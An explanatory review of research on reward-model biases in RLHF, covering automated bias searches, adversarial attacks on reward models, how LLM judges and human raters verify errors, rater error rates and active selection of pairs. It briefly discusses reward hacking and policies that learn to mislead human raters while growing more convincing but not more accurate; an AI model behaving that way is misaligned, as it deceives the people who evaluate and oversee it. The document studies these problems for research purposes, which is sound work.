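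The quotation bias led Wang and colleagues to a more serious one. They wrote their own attribute, specific and subtly false details about the made-up event, and tested it on the same topic. Adding such details raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge picked the version with them only 15.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why policies become more convincing without becoming more accurate, as Wen and colleagues had reported. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a LessWrong post, argues that flaws in Wen and colleagues' experiment probably inflated its effects, although it accepts that the risk is plausible. Wang and colleagues' measurement on Skywork-V2-8B doesn't depend on that experiment.

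A bias may also apply to only some prompts. Putting an answer into a list raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero, but by 2.30 points for requests for how-to guides. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model scores lists higher in general, and the higher scores for how-to guides may well be correct.

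A policy may never pick up habits such as triple spacing or high-scoring gibberish, because ordinary language models rarely write that way. Wang and colleagues still think such biases are worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which ones training will bring out.

### Biases that the search could miss

Wang and colleagues compared their search with a flat one that generates all its candidates at the start and keeps the best. To make the comparison fair, they had every version test 320 attributes. The five-round search started with 64 and added four variations of each of 16 survivors in each of the four later rounds. The three-round search also started with 64 but added eight variations of each of 16 survivors in both later rounds. The flat search started with 64 and added four variations of each before testing any.

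The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search and then the flat one. Each version ran only once because of the cost, and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation. The result suggests that feedback between rounds helps, but there is too little data to show how much.

They also tested whether the proposing step would find a bias they had planted. They used one reward model in both roles. For answers with a chosen feature, they added a fixed number of points to the score in one role and subtracted the same number in the other. The feature was an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or a list. They also added random noise to all the scores to stand in for everything else that affects them.

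The language model often named the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the signal. It did best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many lacked it, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each estimate comes from only ten trials, so a recall of 5 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. The test suggests that the search is unlikely to miss a strong preference for a common feature. It provides little evidence about rare features, which the search has to find by variation, as it did with the triple spaces.

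### RewardExplainer and the cause of a score

When asked why one answer scored higher than another, a language model usually gives a plausible reason, but the reason is often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks each reason by editing both answers. If the stated feature matters, adding it to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower the other's.

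They trained a language model, the explainer, to prefer reasons that had passed both checks over reasons that had not. For one reward model, reasons from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed both checks 36% of the time, and reasons from the best trained explainer passed 48% of the time. For the other two reward models, the best explainers' reasons passed both checks 41% and 45% of the time. Even after this training, more than half the reasons failed at least one check, so developers should not accept an explanation just because it sounds right.

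A feature can pass both checks without being a bias. In one example, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the feature was answering directly before giving context, which a reward model should score highly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer from the start of a good response to the end lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

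To find biases, He and colleagues therefore also require that a feature come from a preference pair on which the reward model contradicts the human preference. They take 50 pairs for each reward model, keep only the features that meet this condition and pass both checks, and use a language model to merge similar ones. In the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they found six biases: padding, prestigious-sounding language, repeating the user's own details, widening the scope of the question, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

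#### When the human preference is wrong

The condition assumes that the human preference is correct. One of the paper's examples concerns a model whose expected accuracy is around 70%, varying by about 2 percentage points between runs. Suppose one answer is "70%, give or take 2 points" and another is "You will get 70%". The reward model correctly gives the answer with the range a higher score, but the rater sees any mention of uncertainty as weakness and prefers the other.

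The reward model now contradicts the human preference. Adding the uncertainty range to the confident answer raises its score, and removing it from the careful answer lowers the score. The feature meets both conditions, so "adds uncertainty ranges" is listed as a bias. The editing test correctly identified what changed R, the reward model's score, but the procedure never measured V, the answer's intended quality.

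The "precise statements of uncertainty" on the real list may mix good and bad cases in this way. The paper's example shows a real flaw, since the edited answer claims "80–90% confidence" with no basis in the prompt. But the written description covers any precise range or caveat, including the honest one above. He et al. also list the same reward model's general preferences, including one for pointing out uncertainty and false premises, which most people would want.

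The phrase "human preference" can be misleading here, because UltraFeedback, the project's main dataset, contains ratings by a language model. The language model's mistakes would pass through the two conditions in the same way as a human rater's.

A mistaken rule can then affect many answers. To correct a bias, He and colleagues take 500 ordinary preference pairs, add the feature to the worse answer in each, and train the reward model to keep ranking the better answer first. GPT-4o checks that the better answer is still better and doesn't have the feature, so the feature appears only in the worse answers. If the feature is honest uncertainty, the reward model may learn to penalize it even if every label is correct. He and colleagues mix in an equal number of ordinary pairs, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

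The correction helped on their own tests. It raised RM-Mistral-7B's score from 70.2 to 78.7 on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to reward hacking, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. The advantage was clearer on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for biases in automatic judges. There, the correction raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it to 70.1. For a newer Skywork model, which started from a higher score, the correction beat ordinary data by less than half a point on both tests.

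### Biases measured against known answers

Researchers can test a reward model without a rater by using questions with known answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way, mostly on mathematics and general knowledge. Four, including Skywork-V2-8B, were recent and ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. The fifth was older and built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

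All five reward models still had a length bias, but most of the newer ones were biased against long answers rather than toward them. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right answers of similar length, and then with padded versions of the right answers, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. Padding made the older reward model more likely to choose the right answer. It made several of the newer ones less likely to, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

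When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy also fell, by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. RM-Mistral-7B, by contrast, gave higher scores to answers that stated their uncertainty precisely. The reward models may simply differ, but the wording probably matters too, since "80–90% confidence" sounds more expert than "I'm not entirely sure." A rule that says only that uncertainty lowers the score would miss the cases where a precise statement of uncertainty raises it.

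The test of sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, took questions that the reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a user message suggesting a wrong answer. Skywork-V2-8B favoured the wrong answer on 31% of these questions. The best of the five reward models did so on 24%, another recent one on 58% and the older one on 63%. Fein and colleagues also found that the order of the options affected scores, and that rewards correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models.

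They reduced some of these biases without retraining by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, hedged from direct answers, and subtracting it before the model computed its score. This worked for length and hedging, and for position in some of the models. For sycophancy, the method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

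These measurements compare R with V, so a rater's mistake can't create a false finding. But they don't show whether the biases came from the raters. The raters may have preferred confident answers when they compared the training answers, or the reward model may have learned this preference some other way.

### Biases from before the ratings

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text in a stage called pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what carries over to the reward model. They gave ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

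The Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included five relationship words and no achievement words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words differed in the same way, even before the models were trained to follow instructions.

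To rule out differences in the ratings as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted.

More ratings helped. On another dataset, about 100,000 pairs reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a similar number did not close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen. Other researchers trained two reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still showed a large gap. Their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities, so it may have preserved its biases too.

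When two reward models trained on the same ratings rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, the ratings can't explain the difference. At most one model can agree with the raters, so at least one departs from them for reasons unrelated to the raters' competence. Often the ratings probably contain little about the question, and the reward model relies on what it learned in pretraining. Adv-RM could miss a bias from pretraining if both of its reward models were built on the same language model.

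### Arguing about a rule

The search by Wang and colleagues treats the judge as right, but they note that the same method can compare any two models, even when neither is strictly better. The result is then a description of how the models differ, and people still have to decide which one is wrong. That decision is easier with a general rule than with separate cases, partly because some faults don't show up in any single case.

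Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a rater who saw one such answer would have had little reason to mark it down. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI had its coding agent compare training outputs with and without the creature words, and found that one reward signal scored the outputs with creatures higher. Once someone has stated the bias in a sentence, people can see the problem without rating hundreds of metaphors.

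Other rules are open to dispute. One of the ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B concerns suggesting that someone who believes a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. In one pair, a user asks the model to confirm that aircraft are spraying chemicals to control the population. The original answer is "I can't help with that", and the edited one adds the suggestion. People would disagree about whether the addition is kind or insulting.

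If a developer sent raters a thousand such pairs, they would judge each one quickly, and the labels would show which opinion was more common but not why. If the rule is stated in words, the developer's staff can ask a psychologist about it and check a few dozen of the pairs for exceptions. They might decide that the suggestion is right when the user mentions distress and wrong otherwise, or that the reward model was right.

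A written rule also makes it worthwhile to check facts. Few raters would look up the capital of Australia for every pair in which one answer is "Sydney". But if the rule is that the reward model favours "Sydney" over "Canberra", one person can look up the capital once and settle the question for all of those pairs.

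## Establishing that the reward model is wrong

An answer that Adv-RM or REFORM produces is only a suspected reward model error. Before counting it as an error or turning it into a training pair, a developer needs a way to judge which of two answers is better. Nobody can observe V, the intended quality, directly, so every method uses a substitute for it.

| Source of the verdict | What the developer assumes | What the check can miss |
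|---|---|---|
| A rule about the answer's origin | The search produces only bad answers, or only good ones | Answers that did not turn out as planned |
| A second reward model | It does not share the first one's mistakes | Mistakes common to both |
| A gold reward model | Its scores are the truth | The gold model's own flaws |
| An LLM judge | It ranks strange answers as reliably as ordinary ones | Answers that fool the judge too |
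| A human rater | The rater knows enough and looks closely enough | Mistakes that the rater shares |

### The definition of a successful attack

Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reward model and the gold reward rank two answers in opposite orders. They approximate the gold reward with a gold reward model, an LLM judge or human annotators, so the success rate depends on which one they choose.

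Two similar answers can meet this condition by chance, so the simulations also required a gold score far below average. Because people and LLM judges only ranked the pairs, only the looser condition applied to their verdicts.

The choice of judge matters most when the fault is subtle. People and both LLM judges confirmed almost all of Adv-RM's attacks on Skywork, but they differed widely on the older attack that replaces words with synonyms. The table shows the percentage of synonym attacks that people and each LLM judge confirmed.

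| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Llama-Nemotron | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Nemotron-4 | 18 | 38 | 2 |

A developer would conclude that synonyms fool Skywork more than half the time if they used only the DeepSeek judge, but almost never if they used only the Llama judge. The judging procedure may explain some of the gap. Each LLM judge compared every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it chose the same answer both times. A judge that often changed its choice with the order would confirm few attacks. The annotators could also rate two answers as equally good.

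### Simulation with a gold reward model

A gold reward model removes this ambiguity by decree, and it can check any answer for almost nothing.

The simulation also removes rater error. The training labels come from the gold model, so H and V are the same, and every disagreement is an error in the trained reward model. Simulations of this kind can show how well a search finds reward-model errors, but not how many rater mistakes it would also collect.

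The gold model here was Llama-Nemotron, the reward model that accepted gibberish in the middle of long texts, so that flaw would count as correct judgment in the simulation.

### Labels that nobody checks

Bukharin and colleagues make training pairs by matching each adversarial answer that passes their filter with an ordinary answer from the chat model and labeling the ordinary one as better. No person or LLM judge looks at the pair. The ordinary answer must score above average, but the score comes from $R_1$, the reward model they are trying to correct.

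Their main evidence for this shortcut is that the two reward models' disagreement had a correlation with the gold score of −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for adversarial ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the gold score that a straight-line relationship with disagreement accounts for, which is about 0.25% for ordinary answers and 49% for adversarial ones.

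That leaves half the variation unexplained, but the label records only that the adversarial answer is worse than the ordinary one, not how much worse. On the simulation's training prompts, the gold model scored the adversarial answer lower 99.3% of the time, so about 7 labels in 1,000 would be wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because the test used only the most extreme of four attacks on each prompt.

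The shortcut looks less safe outside the simulation. Human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron and 79% of those on Nemotron-4. If a developer labelled 1,000 such pairs automatically, the annotators would fail to support about 170 of the labels for Llama-Nemotron or 210 for Nemotron-4, because they either preferred the adversarial answer or saw no difference. These figures are only a rough guide to the errors in Bukharin and colleagues' own training data, because they retrained a different, smaller reward model.

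The rule should also become less reliable as the reward model improves. It assumes that the attack has worked, but each round of retraining makes that less likely, so an answer that scores well in a late round may actually be good.

#### REFORM's assumption about class

Pathmanathan and Huang also label their new answers automatically. They rely on the policy that writes each answer to keep it in its class, preferred or non-preferred, and they do not remove answers that have changed class before adding the new answers to the training data.

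The REFORM paper separately tests the assumption that a new answer keeps the class of the answer it replaces, using GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as judges. The judges give a complete refusal of a harmful request a grade of 1 and a response that fulfils it a 5. The closer a new answer's grade is to that of the answer it replaces, the more "appropriate" it is. By this measure, REFORM's answers mostly kept their class.

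However, the measure rewards similarity to the original answer, which may be bad. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank and manipulate market prices. Both original answers explain how, and raters preferred one of them. REFORM's variant of the preferred answer is a refusal with erratic capital letters, and the reward model scores it below the rejected answer. If a judge gave the preferred answer a 5 and the refusal a 1, the measure would count the refusal as entirely outside the original's class. Yet the resulting training pair would rank a refusal above instructions for a cyberattack, which is correct by any ordinary standard of safety.

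Conversely, a variant that gave equally harmful instructions would pass the check, and REFORM would add it to the training data as a good answer. The check can therefore confirm that the search preserved the original label's meaning, but not that the label was right.

### A cheap detector followed by human review

Geoffrey Irving's point that a detector may raise false alarms as long as it misses little was part of a larger design he described to Filan in 2022. The developer sets the detector's threshold low, so that it flags anything remotely suspicious. People then review only the flagged cases, and their verdicts become training data for a better detector.

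Suppose a search produces 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are bad answers that the reward model overrates. A detector with a high threshold might flag 600 of them, along with 200 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it might flag 950 of them, along with 4,950 false alarms. People would then read 5,900 answers instead of 100,000, and about one in six would be a real error, but they would never see the 50 that the detector missed.

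Filan pointed out that the detector can't flag too much, since one that flagged everything would save no work. This is difficult for reward models, because the natural detector is disagreement between several of them, and the correlation of −0.05 suggests that moderate disagreement is close to useless for picking out bad answers. Irving and Adam Gleave had similarly found that disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to the models' errors, although those reward models all started from the same language model, which may have made them too alike.

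Adv-RM sets its threshold high for the opposite reason. Its false alarms become wrong labels, whereas a false alarm in Irving's design takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a screen of this kind in a study of attacks that try to make chatbots give harmful answers. An automatic judge checked all the outputs, and people then labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. They found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or 22%. Without their review, more than three quarters of the recorded successes would have been false. It is unknown how many harmful outputs the screen missed, because nobody labelled the rest.

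### What human review costs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paid people $1 to compare two answers and explain their choice, which took about four minutes. They collected three judgments per pair, so each pair cost $3. At that price, checking the roughly 1,000 pairs that Adv-RM adds to the training data would cost about $3,000, and checking the 4,253 pairs that REFORM added to Anthropic's dataset would cost about $12,800.

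Simpler labels are cheaper, but they still cost far more from people than from models. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), 530 labels for hate speech in TikTok comments cost $44 from people and $0.57 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Pathmanathan and Huang say they use automatic labels because human labelling is expensive, and they note that a developer could add a round of human review. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which is about models that check each step of reasoning, also calls hand-labelled mistakes expensive to produce.

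The sums above are modest for a company that trains large models, but human verdicts become impractical during the search itself. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so 100 requests could yield a million outputs. Even at the TikTok price of 8.3 cents, labelling each output once would cost $83,000. Adv-RM's adversarial policy also needs a reward for every answer before its next training step, and four minutes per answer would be too slow. It is therefore reasonable to leave people out of the search, but the case for leaving them out of the final check is much weaker.

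### How often judges and raters agree

An LLM judge could do the final check cheaply if it agreed with people on the kind of answer these searches produce. Agreement is only moderate even on ordinary answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier result of more than 80% agreement on general chat. In *DSArena* (2026), which compared AI agents on data-science tasks, three recent judges agreed with human votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons.

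Agreement was much worse on the flagged outputs in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which tested four safety judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Many of the judges scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. One was right on 45% of one chatbot's answers to plain harmful requests and on 58% of another's.

These results come from a test that contained only outputs another automatic judge had already flagged. This excludes obvious refusals and makes the task harder, but the flagged outputs are the ones a developer would want checked again. The human labellers also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so a judge with a different standard could disagree with them without misreading the answer.

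Using several judges didn't solve the problem. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. Their accuracy would not have fallen like this if their mistakes had been independent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, likewise found that adding judges does not necessarily add independent measurements. In that test, a majority vote of eight judges did worse than a single small model trained on human preferences.

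#### Disagreement among people

People disagree on difficult pairs too. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or flattery, while trying to keep everything else the same. The reward models' verdicts differed from the majority vote of three people on 39.4% of pairs.

The majority was often narrow. Bharadwaj and colleagues excluded ties and three-way splits, then counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so the share of unanimous votes can be calculated from their average agreement rates.

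| Exaggerated feature | Reported agreement | Implied share of unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | 57% |
| List formatting | 80.7% | 42% |
| Jargon | 77.3% | 32% |
| Flattery | 74.1% | 22% |
| Length | 71.9% | 16% |

Three people choosing at random between two answers would score 75% on this measure, or about 71% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time, so agreement on flattery and length was no better than chance. The votes on length were still somewhat informative, since the majority preferred the shorter answer on about two thirds of the pairs, but the verdict on any one pair is not very reliable. Agreement was highest on vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the pairs because the task required specialist knowledge, but they also knew what the test was for.

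*JudgeProfile* (2026) asked seven people about 23 pairs, 21 of them chosen because language models disagreed about them. The share of rater pairs who agreed ranged from 100% on some items down to 40%, the result of a three-to-three split. The sample is too small and selective to show how common such splits are.

The way disputed items are selected can make LLM judges appear better than people at rating them. If a researcher picks items because the raters disagreed, those raters are bound to look unreliable on them, while the judge had no part in the selection. An apparent advantage on these items is therefore not enough reason to let LLM judges take over where people disagree. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, a study of ratings of computer code and its documentation. When they put a person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, the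 person showed the same apparent advantage. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the older judges.

#### Agreement with raters and intended quality

Even a large, unanimous panel can show only that the reward model differs from the raters, not from V. For example, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, whereas the LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A reward model that matched the people perfectly would still favour the flattering answer in about half the pairs.

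Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models to resist flattery, and the models then chose flattering answers less often. But the models' measured error rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The researchers call this overcorrection, which is right if the raters had good reasons for liking some of the friendlier answers. If the flattery only made the answers worse, the reward models had moved closer to V and further from the raters. We can't tell from the votes which of these happened.

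## Why a search for disagreements also collects raters' mistakes

If a rater picks one answer from a pair and a reward model scores the other higher, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A developer who knows roughly how often each is wrong can estimate the share of disagreements in which the rater is wrong.

### The share of disagreements in which the rater is wrong

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better by the intended standard. The rater picks the worse one with probability $h$, and the reward model scores the worse one higher with probability $r$. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a rater's mistake on a pair doesn't change the chance that the reward model gets it wrong too. Each pair then has four possible outcomes, and the last column gives the expected number of each in 1,000 pairs when $h$ is 20% and $r$ is 25%.

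| Rater | Reward model | Probability | Do they agree? | Pairs in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $(1-h)(1-r)$ | Yes | 600 |
| Wrong | Right | $h(1-r)$ | No | 150 |
| Right | Wrong | $r(1-h)$ | No | 200 |
| Wrong | Wrong | $hr$ | Yes | 50 |

When both are wrong they agree, because there is only one worse answer to pick. Disagreements therefore come only from the two middle rows, and the share in which the rater is wrong is

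$$\frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r) + r(1-h)}$$

In the example, the rater is wrong in 150 of the 350 disagreements, or 43%.

Suppose that a better reward model is wrong on only 5% of pairs. The raters still make 200 mistakes, and the reward model is right on 190 of those pairs, which produces 190 disagreements. On another 40 pairs, the reward model is wrong and the raters are right. The raters are therefore wrong in 190 of the 230 disagreements, or 83%.

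| Reward model's error rate | Only the rater is wrong | Only the reward model is wrong | Rater's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| 15% | 170 | 120 | 59% |
| 5% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 1% | 198 | 8 | 96% |

More than half of the disagreements are raters' mistakes once raters are wrong more often than the reward model. Each successful round of retraining lowers the reward model's error rate $r$, so a search that finds mostly reward-model errors at first may later find mostly rater errors, even if the raters are as careful as before. Retraining on all the disagreements would then teach the reward model many of the raters' mistakes.

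### Realistic error rates

Nobody can observe the raters' error rate $h$ directly, but agreement between raters gives a rough estimate. Two raters who make independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is $(1-h)^2 + h^2$, which is 68% for an error rate of 20%. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between raters at 60% to 75%, which corresponds to error rates between 28% and 15%. The true rates are higher if raters tend to make the same mistakes, and lower if some disagreements are only matters of taste.

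An error rate of 25% is also realistic for a reward model, at least an older one. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, agreed with the human label on 64.8% of test pairs. If 20% of those labels were wrong, even a perfect reward model would have agreed with only 80% of them. If the label errors were also independent of the model's errors, the model was wrong on about 25% of pairs.

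An automatic judge can already be more reliable than the people who check it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), paid annotators and an automatic scorer answered the same yes-or-no questions about conversations between AI agents. When two annotators rated the same conversation, they agreed on 68% of the answers, and each agreed with the scorer more often than that. Under the simple model above, the annotators were wrong about 20% of the time and the scorer less often, so the annotators were at fault in most of their disagreements with it. This estimate is rough because the model assumes that mistakes are equally likely whether the right answer is yes or no.

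The share of disagreements that are raters' mistakes depends on how often the reward model and the raters are wrong about the answers the search returns. If the search returns gibberish that the reward model overrates 90% of the time and raters misjudge 1% of the time, only about one disagreement in 900 is a rater's mistake. The share can be much higher if the search returns persuasive answers to questions about long passages. Raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were wrong about 41% of the time on such a task before the language model had trained against a reward model. If the reward model were wrong on 30% of these answers, the raters would be at fault in 62% of the disagreements.

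### Errors that the rater and reward model share

Assuming that the errors are independent is convenient but probably wrong, because the reward model learned from raters. The first example had 200 rater errors and 250 reward-model errors in 1,000 pairs. If both are wrong on 150 of those pairs, only the rater is wrong on 50 and only the reward model is wrong on 100. The search can find those 100 reward-model errors but not the other 150, because the rater and the reward model agree on them.

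The reward model now agrees with the rater on 85% of pairs, compared with 65% when the errors were independent, although it is wrong just as often. A developer who measured only agreement would think the model had improved a great deal.

If $s$ is the proportion of pairs on which both are wrong, the rater's share of the disagreements becomes

$$\frac{h-s}{(h-s)+(r-s)}$$

In the example, the rater is at fault in 50 of the 150 disagreements, or 33%, compared with 43% if their errors were independent. But shared errors lower the rater's share only when the reward model is wrong more often than the rater. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 50 pairs and shares 40 of those errors with the rater. The rater alone is then wrong on 160 pairs and the reward model alone on 10, so the rater is at fault in 94% of the disagreements, compared with 83% if their errors were independent.

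Whether a reward model learns raters' errors depends partly on the kind of error. If a rater clicks the wrong button, the mistake is random, and a reward model trained on many labels has no pattern to learn from it. If most raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the mistake is systematic, and the reward model can learn it as easily as a real preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility of a less obvious systematic error, in which a change in the rater's state during the work distorts the labels. If the conditions of the work affect many raters in the same way, their errors won't cancel out, and the reward model may learn them.

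The rater and the reward model can also be wrong on the same pairs because some pairs are hard for both. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 pairs are easy, and the rater and the reward model are each wrong on 5% of them. On the 500 hard pairs, the rater is wrong 35% of the time and the reward model 45%. The overall error rates are still 20% and 25%, and the errors are independent within each group. But both are wrong on 80 pairs instead of 50, even though neither has learned from the other.

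*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores matched average human ratings substantially less well on answers that annotators disagreed about. Part of the drop may occur because an average is a poor summary of divided ratings. But if reward models and raters are less reliable on the same answers, a search for hard cases will tend to raise both error rates.

### Repeated search

A search makes many attempts and keeps those that look like failures, which gives raters many chances to slip. Suppose that a reward model is right every time and that raters slip on 5% of pairs. Every apparent failure is then a rater's mistake. The probability of seeing at least one in $n$ tries is

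$$1-(1-h)^n$$

The chance of finding at least one disagreement is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, in 20 tries and more than 99% in 100 tries. A developer who finds one within 20 tries therefore learns very little about the reward model, since a perfect model would fail the same test almost two times in three.

In this calculation, independence instead means that the rater has a 5% chance of making a mistake on each pair, regardless of any mistakes on the other pairs. This assumption is reasonable for lapses of attention on unrelated questions, but wrong if the same person judges all 20 pairs and every pair is about the capital of Australia.

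Suppose one rater in 20 believes the capital is Sydney and raters make no other mistakes. If a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair, the chance of at least one apparent failure is again 64%. If one rater judges all 20, the chance is only 5%, but all 20 pairs then look like failures. The expected number of false failures is one in both cases. The second case is more likely to mislead the developer, because 20 failures out of 20 look like a serious and reproducible fault in the reward model.

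A search that learned from raters' verdicts would make the problem worse. If a rater mistakenly rejected "Canberra", that verdict would push the search toward more answers about Australia's capital. Adv-RM and REFORM avoid this because their searches don't involve raters.

### Choosing what to ask raters

Developers might collect fewer mistakes if they could predict which pairs would produce a useful verdict. Choosing which examples people label is called active learning, and it is usually done to save money. Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

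A reward model can be uncertain for two reasons, which Irving explained to Filan using a coin. Before the flip, the chance of heads is 50%, and no practical amount of study will improve the guess. This uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric. After the flip, with the coin hidden under a hand, the chance is still 50%, but lifting the hand reveals the answer. This uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic. When a rater's answer to a question depends on mood, the uncertainty is of the first kind, and the reward model learns almost nothing from the answer.

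A single reward model that gives each answer a 50% chance of winning can't show which kind of uncertainty it has. A group of reward models, called an ensemble, might. Uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome can be measured in bits, where a fair coin has one bit. If $p_k$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the first answer and $\mathcal{H}$ is the uncertainty in bits, then

$$\text{reducible} = \mathcal{H}\big(\text{average of } p_k\big) - \text{average of } \mathcal{H}(p_k)$$

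If two models both give 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit and none of it is reducible. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total still one bit. But each model's own uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits are reducible. At most one of these models can be right about the raters, and asking people would help show which.

#### Gleave and Irving's experiment

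Gleave and Irving tested whether such estimates help to choose pairs of summaries. All the pairs already had human labels, so the researchers could hide the labels and reveal only those for the pairs each method selected. Each method could select 4,096 pairs in total, one from each random draw of 16.

None of the three methods tested produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did. The first picked the pair on which a single reward model's prediction was closest to 50%. The second picked the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. The third drew one member of the ensemble at random and picked whatever that member gave the highest predicted reward.

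Gleave and Irving suggested that the first method failed because the pairs with the highest total uncertainty are often those on which raters are inconsistent, so the method uses its budget on answers that are close to random. They thought that irreducible uncertainty varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the reducible part.

The other two methods should have avoided this because they used an ensemble. To find out why they didn't, Gleave and Irving ran a simulation that treated the predictions of a reward model trained on all the data as the truth, which let them measure each prediction's error. The correlation between the ensemble's estimated reducible uncertainty and its actual error was at most 0.36, even with 42 reward models, so the estimate explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because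 they had all started from the same model.

This result comes from one task and one way of building an ensemble. The methods could also choose only from existing pairs. The researchers noted that writing new pairs, as an adversarial search does, might have been more informative.

Better uncertainty estimates would still not remove systematic mistakes. When raters label a pair inconsistently, an ensemble can in principle recognise that the uncertainty is irreducible. But if nearly all raters prefer "Sydney", their labels are consistent. An ensemble that hasn't yet seen the question may be uncertain about it, and collecting labels reduces that uncertainty as intended, but it does so by training every member to prefer the wrong answer.

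### Later experiments on active selection

Selecting pairs can now work better than choosing them at random, but the results depend heavily on the method. Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit summaries with a different ensemble and again found that choosing by reducible uncertainty gave no advantage. They attributed this to repetition, because the method picked many pairs at once without updating the reward model in between, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. When they also rewarded variety among the prompts, they needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice to train a reward model that predicted raters' preferences equally well on Reddit posts. On news articles, which were absent from the training data, they needed 68% fewer.

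*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, reports a much larger gain. Its system generates 16 answers to each prompt and requests a label for the pair on which an ensemble's predictions vary most. It then updates the reward model and the policy before the next batch. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary training with 200,000, although part of the gain came from the frequent updates rather than the choice of pairs.

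One example shows how selecting pairs by the ensemble's disagreement avoids comparisons that raters would decide almost arbitrarily. The policy was asked to classify the sentiment of a comment. The ensemble's predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a rater's choice would be almost arbitrary. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral", which mean different things, so a rater's choice between them would give the reward model useful information.

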